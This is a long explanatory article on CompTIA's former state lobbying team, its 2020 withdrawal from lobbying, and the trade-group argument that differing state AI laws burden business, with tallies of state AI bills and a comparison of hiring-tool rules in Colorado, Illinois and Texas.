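# CompTIA State Government Affairs and the campaign against a patchwork of state AI laws

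## CompTIA's state lobbying team and its closure in 2020

The Computing Technology Industry Association (CompTIA) was a nonprofit trade association for the technology industry until private equity investors acquired its name and certification business in a deal announced in November 2024. Besides certifying IT workers, it ran a lobbying team, State Government Affairs (SGA), that covered all 50 US state legislatures. In August 2020, CompTIA told its members that it was ending all state and federal lobbying. State legislators wrote most of their bills on artificial intelligence after the team closed, in a wave that began in 2023, and no CompTIA campaign on those bills has come to light.

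Technology companies' best-known complaint about state AI bills is that they create a "patchwork", the industry's word for state laws on one subject that differ in scope, duties or penalties. CompTIA had an earlier and smaller role than the trade groups that have pressed this complaint, chiefly TechNet, BSA | The Software Alliance, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose name is easily confused with CompTIA's.

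### What the team did

Companies join a trade association for research, events, training and political representation that few of them would pay for alone. CompTIA started in 1982 as a group for computer dealers and took the CompTIA name in 1992, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2025), a trade publication for IT resellers. In *Reviewing Federal I.T. Workforce Challenges and Possible Solutions*, Hyman (2017) told a House subcommittee on the association's behalf that it had about 2,000 member companies and 3,000 academic and training partners. Some members were managed service providers (MSPs), firms that run other businesses' computer systems for a fee. Their interests sometimes differed from those of computer makers, and the difference became important in 2020.

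State government affairs staff follow bills through the legislatures and warn member companies about the ones that would affect them. They also testify at committee hearings, negotiate amendments with legislators and sign joint letters with other groups. According to TechNet's *Benefits of Membership*, the group's lobbying teams track legislation and report to members on each bill's status and on who else has a stake in it.

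CompTIA sold its own version of this service to companies that did business in several states. It asked readers of an undated recruiting page whether a new regulation had ever surprised their company. CompTIA argued that Congress had become less inclined to legislate solutions to problems and that states were taking them on instead. It said a small or medium-sized business could not afford to deal with this alone, but could join an association with staff in Washington and across the country.

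In August 2017 the team was tracking more than 1,400 bills in 49 states, according to *SGA Mid-Year Meeting at NCSL Well-Attended!* (Callahan, 2017), by Kevin Callahan, then the team's director for the Northeast. The bills fell into five portfolios: education, environment, privacy, procurement and tax. Tracking a bill takes little effort, and the team took a public stand on far fewer. In California, for instance, the news organisation CalMatters lists 28 positions in *Computer Technology Industry Association*, an entry in its database of lobbying positions and testimony. The entry also shows that CompTIA appeared at four Sacramento hearings in April 2017 alone, on bills about gender pay differences, secrecy agreements, career education and new vehicle technology.

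The team's positions came up through committees of member companies. Bush, in *CompTIA's National State Government Affairs Committee Meets*, described one round of this in October 2017, when she was director for the western region:

1. Each policy committee reviewed and updated CompTIA's positions in its own field.
2. The National SGA Committee met in Scottsdale, Arizona, during the association's annual State Tech Summit, discussed the drafts and added more on cybersecurity.
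3. The revised document was due to go to a Policy Executive Board in December for final approval, in time for the 2018 legislative sessions.

At the Scottsdale meeting, the committee also approved a new group on emerging technologies, to cover drones, driverless vehicles, 5G equipment, connected devices and artificial intelligence. AI was thus one of several subjects on the team's list almost three years before the closure.

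This process produced a broad policy document each year. The 2018 edition, CompTIA's *Champion the Tech Entrepreneur*, covers subjects ranging from sales tax exemptions for research materials to recycling rules, student data and how state agencies buy software. CompTIA issued the last known edition, *2020 State Government Affairs Policy Priorities*, on 10 January 2020, seven months before it gave up lobbying.

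Part of the team's job was to get to know legislators. In September 2017 CompTIA hosted a jobs summit of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, at its headquarters in Downers Grove, Illinois. More than 65 legislators and staff came, and one session dealt with the effect of AI and robotics on jobs. Two years later, CompTIA's *Industry Leading Trade Associations Launch United States of Tech* (2019) announced an event series for the same audience. The first event took place in Nashville in August 2019, alongside the legislators' annual summit, and AI was again among the themes. The co-sponsors were TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council, the Consumer Technology Association and the Internet Association, among them groups that would later lobby on AI bills.

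The team was hiring, and may have been growing, in its last full year. On 18 June 2019 CompTIA named Cinnamon Rogers, from the Telecommunications Industry Association, executive vice president for public advocacy, in charge of both the federal and state programmes. In the same announcement, CompTIA wrote of "expanding" advocacy and promoted Alexi Madon to vice president of state government affairs. Later, in an undated release, it appointed Laura Curtis senior director for California and Hawaii, also responsible for state tax policy nationwide. Curtis had been a policy advocate at the California Chamber of Commerce, where she testified, negotiated with legislators and helped member companies settle their positions. Madon welcomed her to "our 50-state advocacy program". Kelly Hitt also held the California and Hawaii job, at the end of more than eight years with the team, according to Platinum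 Advisors' *Kelly Hitt*. Sarah Matz, another senior director, signed a post on the CompTIA public-sector blog on 13 January 2020. All these titles date from before August 2020.

### Right to repair, then everything else

CompTIA's retreat from state lobbying began with "right to repair" bills, which would require manufacturers to give owners and independent shops the parts, tools and manuals they need to fix a product. CompTIA's 2018 priorities had supported the freedom to repair in principle but opposed mandates that might expose trade secrets or fix the price of parts. On 3 February 2020 the association permanently withdrew from all lobbying on the subject. Its two-sentence release on 21 February gave only one reason, that the decision fitted its commitment to the careers of IT professionals, and did not explain how repair bills affected those careers. A plausible explanation is that many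 holders of CompTIA certificates fix computers for a living and had little reason to support an association that sided with manufacturers against them.

Six months later CompTIA emailed its members to say it was giving up all state and federal lobbying on behalf of "our public policy members". Business of Tech, a news programme for IT service providers, published the text in *CompTIA ends their state and federal lobbying efforts*. CompTIA would move those resources, "and more", to work on diversity, inclusion and equal opportunity in the technology workforce, which it called the best way to fulfil its mission. It would, however, keep outsourced help instead of its own staff for significant legislative and regulatory issues facing its "core MSP members".

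The email meant that companies that had joined for the lobbying lost it, while service providers kept reduced coverage. That fits with the repair decision in February, which also favoured technicians over manufacturers. But CompTIA did not link the two decisions, and the reason it gave in August was about the workforce. Nobody at the association cited AI or the difficulty of lobbying in 50 states.

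The journalist at Business of Tech was disappointed on behalf of service providers, and his complaint had little to do with the big technology companies. He had criticised CompTIA for taking what he thought was the wrong side on right to repair, before it became neutral. After that backlash, he had hoped the association would become the advocate for service providers, because he thought they needed state-level societies to deal with regulation and compliance. CompTIA was already strong on certification and community. He wrote that its departure left a need that some other organisation would have to fill.

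### What CompTIA went on doing in Washington

Read literally, "all" lobbying was an overstatement. CompTIA kept several public-sector programmes. An undated CompTIA page lists a trade-compliance practice, a Space Enterprise Council, a council on state and local government and education, and the Public Technology Institute, which trains and advises city and county officials. It also went on writing to the federal government:

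- In September 2020, weeks after the email, CompTIA filed a notice with the General Services Administration, which manages federal purchasing, in support of changes to a rule on the telecoms equipment that contractors use.
- In February 2021 CompTIA joined other trade associations in asking Congress to put cybersecurity money into its next COVID relief bill.
- In May 2021 CompTIA signed a coalition letter that sought a larger budget for the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.
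- In June 2021 CompTIA backed a federal bill on state and local cybersecurity, jointly with the Alliance for Digital Innovation.
- In July 2021 CompTIA urged the Senate to include cybersecurity funding in its infrastructure package.

The head of the Public Technology Institute also testified to a House subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dr. Alan R. Shark* (Shark, 2021) covered how local governments and their IT had fared during the pandemic.

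Most people would call it lobbying to ask Congress for money in a particular bill. But every item on the list is federal, and nearly all of it is about cybersecurity. After August 2020, CompTIA had no counterpart to its state campaigns, with their regional directors and yearly priorities.

AI came up once in this federal correspondence. On 15 June 2022, CompTIA wrote to the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee in support of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2023. The provisions it asked them to consider included a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence for National Security Act. The letter did not concern state regulation of AI.

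Brumidi Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2022) shows that the Washington consulting firm registered to lobby for CompTIA, Inc. on "trade and cyber security", effective 15 December of that year. One of the two lobbyists it names, Charles Cooper, had worked for the association before and appears in ProPublica's *Lobbying by CompTIA Member Services, LLC*, a record of earlier federal lobbying in which the most recent bills date from 2020 and none has AI in its title. A web search of federal filings for 2021 to 2026 found no other new registration for CompTIA and none for its successor. A registration lists the issues a firm expects to handle, so this one does not establish what Brumidi Group worked on in later quarters. It does show that CompTIA was again paying for a lobbyist in Washington little more than two years after it said it had stopped.

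By the time state AI bills began to multiply, CompTIA's contact with lawmakers was about jobs. In November 2023 it brought educators, employers and workforce boards to Washington for two days to talk to policymakers about routes into technology work, such as apprenticeships and community colleges.

### The sale, and the search for AI lobbying since

On 4 November 2024, the private equity firms H.I.G. Capital and Thoma Bravo agreed to buy the CompTIA brand and the certification and training business. The announcement from H.I.G. Capital (2024) said that CompTIA would become a for-profit company and that the nonprofit membership association would separate from it. Todd Thibodeaux, the chief executive, stressed in Digitalisation World's *Sale of certification business allows greater focus on IT channel membership* that "the association itself is not being sold". The proceeds would go into an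 endowment to cover the association's running costs. The list of work it planned to continue included research, events, training and cybersecurity resources, but not lobbying.

The association had sold its name, so on 9 January 2025 it became the Global Technology Industry Association, or GTIA (2025). It said it would serve only the "IT channel", the firms that sell, install and run technology for other businesses. Thibodeaux stayed with the for-profit CompTIA, a training company. In documents from 2025 or later, "CompTIA" therefore refers to that company rather than the old trade association.

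California is the obvious place to check whether either of them has lobbied on state AI bills, because it has considered many such bills and CalMatters compiles positions from testimony and letters to committees. The CalMatters entry for CompTIA covers 2015 to 2018 and then 2023 onwards. It displays ten of 28 positions, all on bills from the 2017–18 session, including CompTIA's opposition to a bill on disclosing bots. The hearings it lists are also from 2017 and 2018.

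A second entry in the same database, CalMatters' *California Computing Technology Industry Association*, combines CompTIA with CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, under some thirty variant names. The database's editors match such names by judgement because the government sources use no common identifier. The entry's positions run into 2026, years after CompTIA's state team closed, and include opposition to AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems. Several of the recent positions are on metal theft, which is more of a concern for companies with cables and towers than for an association that trains technicians. The opposition to AB 1018 is much more likely to be CTIA's, and nothing in the entry supports crediting it to CompTIA.

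Each state keeps its own lobbying register, so the lack of an entry in California does not rule out a contract in another state, perhaps under the "outsourced capacity" that CompTIA kept for service providers in 2020. No document shows that this capacity was used on an AI bill.

GTIA works on AI in other ways. *GTIA Launches Tremendous AI Initiative for MSP Education & Support at ChannelCon* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dan Wensley, told the association's annual conference that 97 percent of MSPs claim to use AI internally but only 20 percent have real governance around it. GTIA responded with programmes for its members: courses, an implementation guide, shared standards and accreditation for managed AI services. The programme closest to public policy is a consortium with a Texas A&M research institute that aims to write a self-regulatory framework for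 the industry before governments impose one. The columnist is enthusiastic and describes the initiatives at length, so he would probably have mentioned a lobbying campaign had there been one.

The *MSP Regulation* page of MSPAlliance, a separate association for managed service providers, includes a position paper of 15 December 2025 on federal versus state regulation of AI.

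## What CompTIA argued about AI and differing state rules

CompTIA made its main public statements on AI between 2018 and 2020 and addressed them to Congress rather than to state legislatures. Its earlier arguments against differing state rules concerned other subjects, mainly data breaches and taxes. These views do not bind GTIA or today's CompTIA.

### AI statements, 2018 to 2020

On 27 September 2018 CompTIA (2018) endorsed the AI in Government Act, a Senate bill to get federal agencies to use more AI. Elizabeth Hyman, then its executive vice president for public advocacy, liked the idea of a federal strategy for investing in and using AI. The bill's duties fell mainly on government rather than on private companies. The House took up a later version on 14 September 2020, according to the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). Congress enacted it that December as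 part of a large spending law, four months after CompTIA stopped lobbying. The law's main result was a federal centre of excellence for AI, according to *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

In June 2019, CompTIA (2019) hosted an educational panel with the House AI Caucus, a group of members of Congress interested in AI. The caucus's two chairs, one from each party, opened the event, and the speakers came from Intel, Dell EMC and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. CompTIA described it as a discussion of AI adoption and its economic and social benefits, and made no specific request of Congress in the announcement.

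CompTIA's most substantial statement on AI is a letter of 1 June 2020, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) published. CompTIA signed it with BSA, the Chamber's technology centre, the Consumer Technology Association and the Information Technology Industry Council. They asked a House spending subcommittee to direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to begin work on an AI risk management framework.

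The signers accepted that AI could do harm when businesses used it in decisions about credit, housing or employment. A system might fail unexpectedly, produce biased results or lack safeguards for accountability. They argued that no single technical or policy solution would fit every case because the risks depended on the application. Companies needed a voluntary framework for managing risk throughout a system's life, and NIST had already produced such frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy.

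CompTIA's letter recognised the problem that state bills on high-risk AI later addressed in decisions such as lending and hiring. The letter proposed voluntary guidance for companies and did not mention state law.

NIST was working on the framework by 2021 and published the first version in January 2023. The Chamber's *2021 Year in Review* noted that a NIST summary had quoted the Chamber's comments twice. The five groups can claim only part of the credit for the framework, because two members of the House, Brenda Lawrence and Will Hurd, had already proposed instructing NIST to write it, and a presidential order had already given the agency a role in AI standards.

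In September 2019, CompTIA also signed ITIF's *An Open Letter to Congress on Facial Recognition*, which opposed a congressional ban on police use of the technology, as did TechNet. The signers preferred performance testing, guidance on good practice and more training for officers. They objected to bans themselves and did not complain that rules differed from place to place. No CompTIA testimony on facial recognition or automated decisions from 2018 to 2020 has turned up.

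### The yearly state priorities

In October 2017, the state team listed AI among the topics for its new emerging technologies committee, but its published priorities barely reflect this. The 2018 edition's section on emerging technologies opens by listing cloud computing, connected devices, drones, mobile payments and blockchain, but not AI. CompTIA wanted a legal environment in which connected devices could spread, and partnerships between government and business to build "smart cities".

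CompTIA's summary of the 2019 state priorities has almost the same list and does not mention AI. CompTIA supported "common sense" data policies to secure networks and promote responsible use of consumer information. It also wanted procurement rules that would help state and local governments and education authorities adopt innovative technology. A legislator could not tell from positions this broad whether CompTIA was for or against, say, a mandatory audit of hiring software.

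The announcement of the 2020 edition lists no topics, and no copy of the edition itself has been found, so CompTIA may have added AI as a topic in its last year of state lobbying.

The team's work is a better guide to its interests than its list of principles. According to *Breaking Barriers*, its review of 2018, CompTIA tracked more than 1,100 state bills, 435 of them on privacy. It supported a delay to California's new consumer privacy law and won some exemptions for industry. It disliked the law but preferred it to a proposed ballot initiative that would have let consumers sue over every violation, not only data breaches. The review also mentions state bills on taxes, driverless vehicles, drones, blockchain and procurement, but lists no state work on AI.

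CompTIA surveyed state officials as buyers of AI. Its annual survey of health and human services leaders, announced in *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Machine Learning Poised to Make Major Impact* (2019), covered the technology their own agencies were adopting.

### One rule for data breaches

CompTIA made its fullest argument for a single national rule on the subject of breach notification. Breach notification laws require an organisation to tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal information. California passed the first one, and 46 states had one by July 2013, when Dan Liutikas, CompTIA's chief legal officer, testified to a House subcommittee.

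In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Reporting Data Breaches* (2015), the subcommittee's chairman, Lee Terry, gave an example of the difficulty. A company had lost the data of just over 500 customers who lived in 44 states, so it had to notify them under 44 sets of rules. For each state, it had to check whether the lost data counted as personal information, whether the breach was serious enough to report, and how soon the notice was due.

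Liutikas proposed six principles for a federal law to replace these rules. Hyman made a similar proposal to the same subcommittee in January 2015 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *What Are the Elements of Sound Data Breach Legislation?*, 2016). The table lists their proposals alongside the differences that Terry and a wireless industry witness described in 2013.

| Question | How state laws differed | What CompTIA wanted |
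|---|---|---|
| Which data count? | Three states included encrypted or redacted data; five included public records; four included birth dates and mothers' maiden names | A limited set of sensitive data, with an exemption where thieves could not read it |
| Which breaches require notice? | Some states exempted immaterial breaches and others did not | Only those likely to cause harm, above a minimum number of people |
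| How soon? | Some states set a fixed period; others required notice "without unreasonable delay" | A reasonable time, with allowance for risk assessment and police work |
| Who enforces? | Each state had its own law to enforce | A federal agency, with state attorneys general as a fallback and no private lawsuits |

CompTIA based its case on small companies. In written testimony quoted in a CompTIA press release (2013), Liutikas argued that an IT firm thinking of expanding into another state had to take on that state's breach rules, and that a national framework would remove this obstacle. Hyman added that small firms often turned to insurers, payment processors or outside lawyers after a breach, and that none of these was cheap. The rules also kept changing, and legislators in seven states had introduced 17 breach bills in the first two weeks of their 2015 sessions.

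Hyman's account of this real cost is believable, though she put no figure on it in her opening statement. She went too far when she said that the state laws gave consumers "no additional protection" because no two were exactly the same. Laws can differ because some protect people better. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that national businesses often followed the strictest state law everywhere, which also benefited people in states with weaker laws.

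Pallone's point is also relevant to the cost, because a company that can satisfy most states by obeying the strictest one does not really face 47 separate sets of rules. That approach fails only if obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Hyman said many of the laws did conflict, but she gave no example in her statement or when the chairman asked her why a single standard mattered.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor on the same panel, thought industry was overstating the differences. He compared them to the differences between two varieties of apple. He said businesses complied with 50 sets of state law all the time, and plenty of firms existed to help them. He would accept a little preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, but warned that broad preemption could leave gaps. For instance, a federal law that covered only digital records might cancel state protection for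 paper ones.

Hartzog also warned that people would lose protection if Congress narrowed the definition of personal information or required a showing of harm before notice. CompTIA was asking for both a limited definition and a harm test. Its proposal therefore went beyond uniformity, which Congress could also have achieved by adopting the toughest state's law nationwide. Many of the proposal's details would have lightened the duty to give notice.

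Joe Barton, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the full committee, said in 2013 that he wanted a federal bill to replace the patchwork, but one that set a baseline without limiting the states. That compromise would have defeated CompTIA's purpose. Hyman told the subcommittee that a federal standard must not become a 48th standard for states to add to.

The Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015 came closer to what she wanted. The House Energy and Commerce Committee passed it by 29 votes to 20, but CompTIA held back its endorsement. In *Data Breach Bill Advances to House Floor*, CompTIA said it strongly supported preempting state laws but also wanted action by the Federal Trade Commission to end any lawsuit by a state attorney general over the same breach. Congress never enacted the bill. Three years later, Miller (2018), in *Testimony of John Miller*, still described the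 same differences to another House committee on behalf of the Information Technology Industry Council. By then, only Alabama and South Dakota had no breach law.

### Taxes across state lines

CompTIA used the same reasoning about employees who travel for work. Some states require a visitor to file an income tax return after a single day's work there, while others set thresholds by length of stay, income or both, according to the Office of Senator John Thune's *Thune, Cortez Masto Introduce Bill to Alleviate Burdensome Tax Requirements* (2025). A technician who visits customers in five states could have to file five returns, and the employer may have to withhold tax for each state.

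The Mobile Workforce State Income Tax Simplification Act would let a state tax a visitor's wages only if the visitor worked there for more than 30 days in a year. CompTIA (2018) supported it, complaining about the "current patchwork" of filing rules and the "extraordinary expenses" of complying with them. Under the bill, a technician who spent a week working in each of five states would owe state income tax only in their home state.

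The bill has never become law, although the House has passed it more than once, including the 2017 version, as Steptoe's *House Passes Mobile Workforce Bill* reports. Members introduced it again in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Mobile Workforce State Income Tax Simplification Act of 2026* (2026). Some states have moved towards the same rule on their own, so differences between states can shrink without Congress, although slowly and not everywhere. The National Taxpayers Union's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Should Include Two Important Interstate Commerce Reforms* names Alabama, Montana, Illinois and Indiana as states that recently adopted 30-day thresholds.

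There is less evidence of CompTIA's position on the Digital Goods and Services Tax Fairness Act, a bill to stop states from taxing the same download twice or taxing digital goods more heavily than physical ones. ProPublica lists the 2015 and 2019 versions, neither of which became law, among the bills that CompTIA's federal lobbyists worked on. CompTIA probably supported them, given its position on the other tax bill, but a lobbying record does not show which side a client took.

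### The tracking software bills

In early 2019 CompTIA fought a set of state bills for a different reason. TransparentBusiness, a New York software company, was lobbying for laws requiring state contractors to install software that monitored their work. Under the bills, contractors with at least $100,000 of state work would have had to take a screenshot every three minutes and keep the images for seven years, according to StateScoop's *Industry groups urge state legislators to oppose tracking software bills*. Most versions also required a log of keystrokes and mouse movements. Oregon's *House Bill 3002* (2019) would have barred agencies from paying certain invoices unless the contractor had verified the work with such software.

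On 4 March, CompTIA (2019) objected that the bills would expose contractors and citizens to "massive privacy and security vulnerabilities" and would measure typing instead of results. It also signed an open letter with 13 other groups, including TechNet and associations of accountants and engineers. In the letter, which Route Fifty (2019) described, the groups calculated that one full-time contractor would generate 800 screenshots a week. The images could include passwords and health records, which nobody could remove before the software stored them. The groups suggested that states write oversight and clear performance measures into their contracts from the start.

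Alex Konanykhin, who ran TransparentBusiness, replied that "spyware" was the wrong word because contractors would control the software and the stored data. He thought his opponents were defending contractors who overbilled. Legislators mostly sided with the opponents. StateScoop found that only one of the 32 states where the bills appeared, New Jersey, had advanced its bill, and the governor had not yet acted on it. CompTIA's influence on the outcome is hard to separate from that of the states' own chief information officers, who had publicly opposed the bills in February.

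The bills all seem to have come from one template, with slight variations, so contractors would have faced much the same rule in every state that passed one. CompTIA still opposed the bills because it thought the rule was bad.

### "50 different approaches"

CompTIA came closest to a general argument against differing state laws in a 2018 interview with Hyman, *How Technology Advocacy Can Impact Your Business*. She said that state legislators covered hundreds of topics in a short session and might not understand the details of what they wanted to regulate. She added that the results were especially hard to deal with "when 50 states take up the same issue with 50 different approaches", and that consumers lost out when the laws confused people.

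In the interview, Hyman listed AI, robotics and driverless vehicles among the new technologies that made policymakers uneasy, but she did not connect AI with conflicting state laws. CompTIA might well have applied its breach notification argument to AI if it had still been lobbying in 2023, but that is a guess. In the surviving documents, CompTIA generally favors uniform rules but has no developed position on state AI laws.

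## The argument that differing state AI laws burden business

Trade groups now make much the same case about AI that CompTIA once made about data breaches. It has four premises:

1. States are passing AI laws that differ from one another. TechNet, in its policy principles of January 2026, describes "a fragmented legal landscape" in which the rules vary in scope and substance.
2. A company that sells nationwide must obey all of these laws, or at least the strictest. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, say that such businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws".
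3. Small firms bear the heaviest cost. An advocacy group for startups presses this point in Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025).
4. The cost outweighs whatever the separate laws protect. TechNet comes closest to saying so. It argues that anti-discrimination laws already apply to AI in housing, health, employment and lending, so further duties would be "unnecessarily duplicative" and would chill innovation.

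On 1 December 2026, CCIA (2026) repeated the complaint when it announced its yearly report on state AI bills. It said that varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards can raise compliance costs and make it harder to develop new technology, but the announcement gave no figure for these costs. The argument needs separate evidence that differing laws are expensive to obey and that the expense outweighs the laws' benefits.

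### Many bills, fewer laws

Trade groups often start with the number of bills. Crenshaw and Richards cite more than 1,100 AI bills for 2025, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) gives more than 1,500, in 45 states, for 2026. Most state AI bills fail and so impose no requirements. Others apply mainly to government. The public sector's own use of AI was the most common topic in 2025, at 20 percent of bills, according to a University of Florida analysis described in AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*.

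The tallies also differ. BSA's *2025 State AI Wave Building After 700 Bills in 2024* (2024) counted almost 700 bills that year, up from 191 in 2023. BSA combined its own tracking with commercial databases and included bills on everything from deepfakes to government use. It said just under 20 percent of the bills became law, but 113 out of almost 700 is about 16 percent. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the policy site MultiState.ai, gives slightly lower totals for the same year.

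The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry, academia and civic groups, used a much narrower definition. Its report, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), tracked only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. It left out bills that mention AI in passing, change criminal law or deal with subjects such as elections and public education. It included bills on government use if they were likely to impose requirements on vendors. The report counted 210 bills in 42 states, of which about 9 percent became law.

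A fourth set of figures comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, its director, Brennen (2026), counts laws but excludes those on data centres.

| Tally | Period | What it counts | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | 2024 | AI bills of all kinds | almost 700 | 113 |
| *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 2024 | AI bills of all kinds | 634 | 99 |
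| *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 2025 | AI bills of all kinds | 1,208 | 144 |
| Brennen | 2025 | AI laws of all kinds | not given | 159 |
| Gluck and colleagues | 2025, to October | Bills that could affect private companies | 210 | about 20 |
| Brennen | 2026, to 1 July | AI laws of all kinds | not given | 109 |

The figure of about 20 matters most for the patchwork argument. Gluck and colleagues say in their introduction that most of the enacted bills concerned government use or state investment, but they later count twenty laws with direct obligations for industry, which would account for the whole 9 percent. The later version is more credible because they name and describe many of the laws. Still, twenty is closer to a maximum than an exact count, because nine of the twenty were still waiting for a governor's decision, and the governor of California vetoed a chatbot bill, AB 1064, that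 they list as enacted.

Tallies of bills can understate the burden the trade groups describe, because laws accumulate from year to year and the tallies omit rules written by agencies, such as the one on automated decisions that California's privacy regulator finished in September 2025.

CCIA's *Artificial Intelligence 2025 State Landscape* (2025) sorts bills into six categories, including chatbots, watermarks, deepfakes and safety rules for advanced models. One category consists of bills to set up task forces and study groups, which CCIA welcomes. The paper includes both new bills and ones carried over from 2024. Neither it nor the December 2026 announcement gives a total. The announcement says that nearly every state with an active session introduced AI legislation, and it names California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active on "guardrails".

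In 2026, legislators seem to have introduced more bills and passed slightly fewer laws than in 2025. By 1 July, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025, according to Brennen. Legislative schedules explain part of the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even years, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). Ten of the states without a new law were also still in session in July, including California, which has since enacted several.

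The laws also have more in common than their number suggests. CCIA itself says that legislators often borrow from other states. No state copied all of Colorado's 2024 law in 2025, but Gluck and colleagues found its concepts of "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" in new laws in Utah and Montana, and in laws on government use in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, and Brennen reports that most of these build on the 2025 laws of California and New York. Illinois followed the same two states in regulating the most advanced AI models, but added a yearly independent audit.

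Despite this borrowing, the chatbot laws differ on age verification and parental supervision, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) calls the result "increasingly fragmented". It is true that states are passing different AI laws, but the laws that bind companies probably number in the dozens, not the thousands, and many are variations on a few models.

### A hiring tool in Colorado, Illinois and Texas

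Suppose a vendor sells applicant-scoring software to employers in Colorado, Illinois and Texas. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the state's 2024 AI law before that law took effect, imposes duties starting on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, in force since 1 January 2026, added AI to the state's civil rights law. Texas's House Bill 149 also took effect on 1 January 2026.

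| | Colorado | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Vendors and employers doing business in the state | Employers with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year | Companies that develop or deploy AI in the state |
| What the vendor must do | Give employers documentation and notice of important updates; keep records for three years | Nothing directly | Not build the tool with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
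| What the employer must do | Give notice; explain a rejection within 30 days; offer correction of data and human review; keep records for three years | Give notice; avoid discriminatory effects; not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait | Not use the tool with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | A state agency, or the applicant in court | Attorney general |

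LegiScan's *Comments* summarises the Illinois duties, and SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* explains the two routes of enforcement. Texas has the lightest rules for this tool. Under its law, an unequal effect on a group does not by itself prove intent. According to Gluck and colleagues, a company also has a defence if it fixes a violation and follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

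The laws differ partly in scope. Colorado's law applies only if the tool's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law exempts a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The Illinois definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations. Software that only summarised CVs might therefore fall outside Colorado's law but inside the Illinois one. The vendor would have to pay a lawyer to work this out, even if the answer required no change to the product.

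Most of the other differences are added duties. Of the three states, only Colorado requires an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, a human review after a rejection. A separate 2019 Illinois law on AI analysis of video interviews requires employers to explain how the AI works and get the applicant's consent beforehand, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Colorado's law also voids certain contract clauses in which a vendor and an employer agree who will pay for a violation, according to *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, by the employment lawyers Argento, Gordon and Wang. A vendor with one standard contract for all three states might have to rewrite it.

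None of the three laws seems to require anything that another forbids, so the vendor could sell one version everywhere. It would ignore zip codes, come with the documentation Colorado requires and notify every applicant. Employers would test the results for discriminatory effects, get consent for video analysis, explain rejections and offer a human review. Together, these steps exceed what any one state requires, so the Chamber's phrase about the "most restrictive" law is slightly inaccurate. Colorado is strictest on procedure, and Illinois on outcomes and lawsuits.

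The vendor could also limit Colorado's procedures to the applicants that Colorado's law covers, since an employer usually knows where an applicant lives and where the job is. A single nationwide version makes sense only when it costs less than maintaining separate ones. A company that must follow the laws of every state where it does business therefore does not always have to apply the strictest one to everyone.

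Even with a single version, an applicant in Illinois could still sue, which no product design can prevent. Illinois and Colorado could also end up with forms that do not match, because some details are unsettled. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) announced proposed rules on notices in May 2026, and Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on explanations and human review.

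The claim is stronger for rules on how companies train models than for rules on hiring notices, because a developer may train a model once and sell it everywhere. According to Engine, a 2026 Tennessee law, SB 1493, makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and lets courts order a model's retraining. If that reading is right, a developer could not comply by changing a notice for users in Tennessee, and the law would affect the product in every other state.

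### What the cost estimates measure

The largest published figures come from the Chamber's own economic analysis, which Crenshaw and Richards summarise. It builds on a study of Colorado's 2024 law by the Common Sense Institute, which projected that the law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. The article does not say who paid for that study. The Chamber, which lobbies for businesses, applied the institute's method to the whole country, using a commercial model of the economy from a firm called REMI. The analysis produced two national estimates:

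- If Colorado's requirements slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17 percent, the country could lose 92,000 jobs.
- If productivity fell by 1 percent, as the institute projected for Colorado, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

The second result depends heavily on the 1 percent fall in productivity, and the article does not explain where that number comes from. The totals are also hard to reconcile with the Colorado study. Colorado accounts for about 2 percent of the national economy, so scaling its projected losses up to the whole country would give around 2 million jobs and $350 billion. Output and GDP are different measures, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

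A more basic objection is that the Chamber assumed Colorado's requirements applied nationwide, which would mean the same rules in every state rather than a patchwork. Its figures estimate what one strict law would cost, and they would be just as relevant if Congress had passed that law. Colorado's law also never took effect. Its replacement drops the risk management programmes and impact assessments that made up much of the burden, so the estimates are of little use for predicting what Colorado employers will pay in 2027.

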